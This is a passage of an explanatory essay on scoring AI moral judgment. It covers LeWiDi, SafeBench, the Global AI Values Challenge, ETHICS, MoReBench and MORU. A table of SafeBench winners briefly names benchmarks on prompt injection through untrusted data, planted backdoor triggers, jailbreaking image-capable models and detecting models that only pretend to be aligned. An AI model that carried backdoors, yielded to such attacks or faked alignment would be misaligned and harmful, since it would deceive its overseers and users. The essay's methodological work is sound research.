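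### From majority labels to individual annotators

The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions illustrate how changing the scoring method can redirect research. In 2021, the organizers scored entries both on the majority label and on cross-entropy against the distribution of annotators' answers. In 2023, they made the distribution the main target. In 2025, they measured the distance between predicted and observed distributions and added a separate task, predicting each annotator's answer.

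Suppose six of ten annotators call the nurse's silence wrong. The distance in the table is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and observed shares for the two answers.

| Predicted probability of "wrong" | Matches the majority label | Cross-entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.72 | 0.30 |

A score based on the majority label ranks a prediction of 0.99 above one of 0.45. Both scores based on the distribution reverse that order, because 0.45 is much closer to how people divided. An entrant who moved a prediction from 0.99 to 0.6 would have gained nothing under the older majority-label score.

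A benchmark that asks entrants to predict each annotator's answer, rather than only the majority label, can still reward them for predicting the majority label every time. Suppose six of ten annotators answer "wrong" and four answer "acceptable", and the score is the share of annotators whose answers the model mispredicts. A model that predicts six "wrong" and four "acceptable" answers but assigns them to people at random mispredicts 48% on average, while a model that predicts "wrong" for all ten mispredicts only 40%. An entrant who can't tell the annotators apart therefore does best by ignoring the minority. Trying to predict minority answers improves the score only if entrants can learn something about each person, for example from that person's earlier answers.

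Entrants responded to these scores. In 2023, some teams trained on soft labels, and others modelled annotators separately and combined the predictions. The 2025 entries described earlier also predicted whole distributions or individual annotators. Teams competing only to match the majority would have had little reason to build these systems.

Most of the competition data are not about morality. The 2021 competition included parts of speech, humor and photographs. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, abuse and misogyny, and the 2025 edition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The 2023 data come closest, because whether a message is abusive is partly a moral question, but none of the competitions included judgments of whether someone had acted rightly.

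This limits what the results show about moral cases. A method that predicts which readers will miss a sarcastic cue might poorly predict how people weigh honesty against kindness.

### SafeBench and the Global AI Values Challenge

The Center for AI Safety returned to benchmark prizes in March 2024 with SafeBench, funded by the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. The contest reused a name from the FTX period. In January 2023, the ML Safety Report's *Robustness and evolution* still listed a $500,000 SafeBench competition as open, presumably the one that lost its funding.

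The new contest offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, for a total of $250,000. According to the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*, it had four categories: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The alignment category covered models that represent hard-to-specify human values, so a benchmark for moral uncertainty would have fit there.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes the eight winners, chosen from nearly 100 entries. None is about moral uncertainty.

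| Winner | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | Attacks on AI agents through untrusted data |
| BackdoorLLM | Hidden triggers planted in language models |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | Getting round the safeguards of models that accept images |
| Poser | Detecting models that only pretend to be aligned |
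| SAD | A model's knowledge of itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | Finding errors in laboratory protocols |

The judges may have received no good entry on moral uncertainty, but two of their criteria would also have made it hard for one to win. One was how easily people could evaluate the measurements. Most of the winning benchmarks have answers that someone can check, such as whether an attack works or whether a protocol contains a given error. Poser uses 324 pairs of models that its developers trained themselves, so they know which model in each pair is deceptive. CLASH similarly fixes the answer by describing a character as torn between two values, but real cases don't include such a description.

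The rules also required benchmarks to distinguish safety from general capabilities. This is difficult for contested cases, because predicting whether people would disagree about a story requires understanding it. In the ETHICS test, RoBERTa-large was best both at judging scenarios and at finding contentious posts. Someone proposing a benchmark for moral uncertainty would have to show that a higher score meant more than better reading comprehension. One way would be to compare models that predict clear verdicts equally well.

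Microsoft Research Asia's *Global AI Values Challenge* (2026) opened with the question of how an AI system should respond when honesty conflicts with kindness. Between May 7 and August 31, researchers could submit realistic dilemmas with proposed answers and supporting reasons. The official page described the competition as invitation-based. Accepted submissions could earn RMB 200 or RMB 500, roughly $30 or $70.

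AI models first tried each submitted dilemma, and only those they failed to answer correctly went on to experts in fields such as psychology, philosophy and computer science. The experts judged difficulty, originality, logical soundness and the quality of the supporting reasons.

The filter is a sensible way to find hard questions, but "incorrect" here means different from the contributor's answer. The filter therefore also selects dilemmas for which that answer is mistaken or only one of several defensible ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 dilemmas have a sound answer, and models disagree with it on 10% of them. The other 100 have a doubtful answer, and models disagree with it on 80%. Then 90 dilemmas with sound answers and 80 with doubtful ones pass the filter, so the doubtful share rises from 10% to 47%.

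The experts would then have to remove most of these cases, and they may not agree much with each other on questions chosen for difficulty. If a contributor proposed that the nurse should tell the patient at once, and the models suggested first asking what the patient wants to know, the filter would count the models' answer as a failure. Contributors could be asked to mark contested dilemmas, and several experts could answer each one before seeing the proposed solution. This would help separate hard questions from those with doubtful answer keys.

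### Objections to scoring moral answers

The labels in existing benchmarks are also open to dispute. In the utilitarianism section of ETHICS, each label records which of two scenarios is better for the person described. Two philosophers relabelled samples from the dataset and disagreed with the original labels on 19% of these pairs. If the philosophers were right each time, a perfect judge would score 81%, and a model could rank higher only by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes.

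The philosophers may have mislabeled some pairs. Other pairs may be contested, because how pleasant an experience is depends on the person, and some descriptions may leave out a detail that matters. A mistaken label needs correcting, a contested pair needs a soft label, and an incomplete description needs rewriting. Two people's judgments aren't enough to show which fix a pair needs, but asking another 50 people about the disputed pairs would help.

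A model can also score well on a benchmark and still judge inconsistently. Language models have outscored people on ethics datasets and then reversed their verdicts when cases were reworded without changing the moral content. Suppose a model is right on 90% of cases in their original wording and on 90% after rewording, but changes its verdict on 15% of them. It is right on both wordings for only 82.5% of cases. A benchmark could report this figure beside ordinary accuracy to give developers a reason to improve it.

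Benchmarks often share material. The same Reddit forum supplied stories for Scruples, the long scenarios in ETHICS, and the dilemmas that Russo and colleagues used. ValuePrism began with situations that people had typed into Delphi's demo. Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives paired with moral and immoral actions, drew on Social Chemistry, according to *ABHBench* (2026). A new dataset can inherit the gaps in its source, and a method's success on three datasets built from one forum is much weaker evidence than success on three independent ones.

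*ABHBench* classifies ETHICS as a test of single exchanges with mostly binary judgments, focused on human conduct rather than on what an AI agent should do. A binary label cannot show that the nurse's case is contested, and a verdict on the nurse does not determine what a hospital's AI assistant should do when the patient asks it directly.

*ABHBench* takes the agent's perspective, but its summary score is the percentage of a model's choices that are moral minus the percentage that are not, so a 60–40 split scores 20 points. A model that leans 60–40 on every case gets the same score as one that is certain of the moral option in 60% of cases and certain of the other option in the rest. Researchers would need each model's probabilities for each case to tell the two models apart.

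A more basic objection is that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics at all. The argument can be set out like this.

1. A benchmark scores answers against a key.
2. To measure how ethical a system is, the key would have to contain the morally correct answers.
3. There is no agreed method for establishing which answers those are, and philosophers use moral dilemmas mainly to test theories and intuitions, without supplying a key.
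4. So the score measures agreement with the people who wrote the key.

The argument is persuasive against claims such as "this model is 90% ethical". A moral realist could reply that correct answers exist even if people disagree on how to find them, but the benchmark's designers would still have to show that they had found them. That would be easier in cases where doubt would be strange, such as whether torturing people for fun is wrong.

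The objection has much less force against a benchmark that tests predictions of how people divide. If the key records that 55 of 100 oncology nurses called the silence wrong, it is correct as long as the researchers counted accurately and described whom they asked. The score still measures agreement with people, but researchers no longer present it as a measure of anything else. It leaves open how certain anyone should be that the silence was wrong.

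### What would be lost without a benchmark

The call for benchmark ideas opened with the claim, paraphrased from Lord Kelvin, that you can't improve what you can't measure. This is doubtful as a general rule, since people improved their moral views long before anyone scored them. A better argument for benchmarks is what researchers have learned by using them.

Shared tests have exposed ideas that sounded reasonable but did not work well. In the ETHICS test, training a classifier on clear moral cases did not reliably make it unsure about contested ones. Scruples had a fixed dataset and score, so when Senthilkumar and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models four years later, it was easy to see that these models did worse than RoBERTa. Both failures would have been easier to miss if each group had used its own cases.

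Abandoning benchmarks would not remove the value judgments either. A company that puts an assistant in a hospital would still have to decide whether the assistant handles requests like the family's well enough, and without a public test it would rely on private ones. Outsiders can inspect a public benchmark's labels, which is how the philosophers could dispute those in ETHICS.

A public score can do harm if people think it measures more than it does. A narrow name helps prevent this. A hospital would be less likely to buy a system for its high score on "predicts the votes of Reddit commenters" than for one on "ethics". It also helps if different people design the tests. Two of the three judges for the benchmark ideas competition, Dan Hendrycks and Collin Burns, had helped create ETHICS, and Hendrycks was later a judge for SafeBench. Their experience was an advantage, but a small group of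 judges can pass on its own assumptions about what a good test looks like.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

If informed, reasonable people can reach different moral conclusions, evaluators could stop scoring a model's conclusions and instead check whether it reasons well, applies its standards consistently, and can adopt a moral outlook that a user specifies. They could also replace tidy scenarios with long, unfiltered streams of information, so that the model has to find the moral problem itself. When Kilov and colleagues mixed irrelevant facts into their stories, models performed worse, which suggests that this last change would matter.

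MoReBench is a large attempt to score reasoning. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, describes it as a set of 1,000 scenarios in 16 settings, from personal relationships to bioethics, with 23,018 human-written criteria, or about 23 per scenario. The scenarios are morally ambiguous, and more than one conclusion may be defensible.

For the nurse's case, criteria of this kind might include recognizing the patient's right to know, considering that the patient may not want to know, taking the family's reasons seriously, and not recommending a lie. A reply that recommends telling the patient today and one that recommends asking the patient first could both meet all four. The score then depends on how well each reply handles these considerations, so guessing a preferred verdict doesn't raise it.

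MoReBench found that neither a model's size nor its scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks reliably predicted how well it did on the benchmark. Moral reasoning may be a partly separate skill that standard training does not improve much, or the scores may depend on habits of style, such as how many considerations a model lists. Comparing replies of the same length would help decide between these explanations.

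A list of 23 criteria rewards coverage, so it may favor longer replies. A reply that discusses the three facts the nurse's decision depends on could score below one that mentions 15 considerations in passing. Evaluators can give important criteria more weight and deduct points for irrelevant material, but they then have to decide what is important, which is often the moral question itself.

The people who write the criteria can therefore still favor one verdict. Suppose one writer puts the patient's rights first and asks whether the reply affirms the right to know, rules out lying and recommends prompt disclosure. Another asks whether it affirms the right to know, explores what the patient wants and involves the family. "Tell the patient today, without lying" meets all three of the first writer's criteria and one of the second's. "Meet the family, then ask the patient how much they want to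 know" meets one of the first writer's and all three of the second's. The two writers rank the replies in opposite orders, although both could sincerely claim to be scoring only the reasoning.

A useful check would be to have separate panels independently write criteria for the same scenarios, then rank the models under each set. If the rankings agreed, the choice of panel would matter less. Panels should also differ in relevant ways. Philosophers, nurses and people who have been seriously ill might all write good criteria for this case, and the differences between their lists would also be informative.

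Grading adds another source of error. Checking 23,018 criteria for every model is too much work for people to repeat often, so evaluators usually give the job to another language model. If that grader is right about each criterion 90% of the time, a model that meets 80% of the criteria would score 74%, and one that meets 40% would score 42%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 32, but the order stays the same. A grader that favored a particular style could change the order.

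MoReBench is also limited as a test of moral uncertainty because, if all its scenarios are ambiguous, a model can add "reasonable people disagree about this" to every reply without losing points. To reward models for recognizing contested cases, a benchmark also needs clear cases in which the same remark lowers the score. Evaluators could then score the remark by comparing how often it appears in contested and clear cases.

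A separate set of 150 scenarios, MoReBench-Theory, tests whether models can reason within five moral theories: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, while contractarians base morality on agreements that serve each person's interests. The developers found that models did especially well with utilitarianism and Kantian deontology.

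Fixing the theory makes the criteria easier to defend, because they concern what a Kantian should consider rather than what is right. Experts can still disagree about what a theory requires, as they do about whether Kant's theory forbids lying to a murderer. A model could also reason perfectly within all five theories without indicating how much credence each deserves.

Inspect Evals' *MORU* (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty) is much smaller. It has 67 questions in each of three languages (English, Malay and Hindi), or 201 in total. The largest of its four sources, Europa, supplies 34 questions on subjects such as missions whose goals conflict with the welfare of organisms. Fourteen of them involve trade-offs and harm, six concern moral status, five cover research ethics, and five cover "epistemic humility", meaning how the model reasons when it is unclear whether an organism is sentient.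 Two test whether the model accounts for the scale of the harm.

Like the earlier insect example, these topics involve two kinds of doubt. Whether an organism can feel anything is largely a question of fact, while how much its welfare should count against a mission's goals is a moral question. A model's answers could show sensible doubt about sentience but too much confidence about moral status. A single score for reasoning under uncertainty could hide that overconfidence, which is the weakness that matters most here, so the two should be reported separately.

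With so few questions, those separate scores would be rough. If each answer either passed or failed, one answer would change a score based on five questions by 20 percentage points. Even across 67 questions, a model with a true pass rate of 70% could easily score between about 59% and 81%. If the Malay and Hindi questions are translations of the English ones, they are useful for testing whether a model's judgments depend on the language but add much less precision than 134 new questions would.
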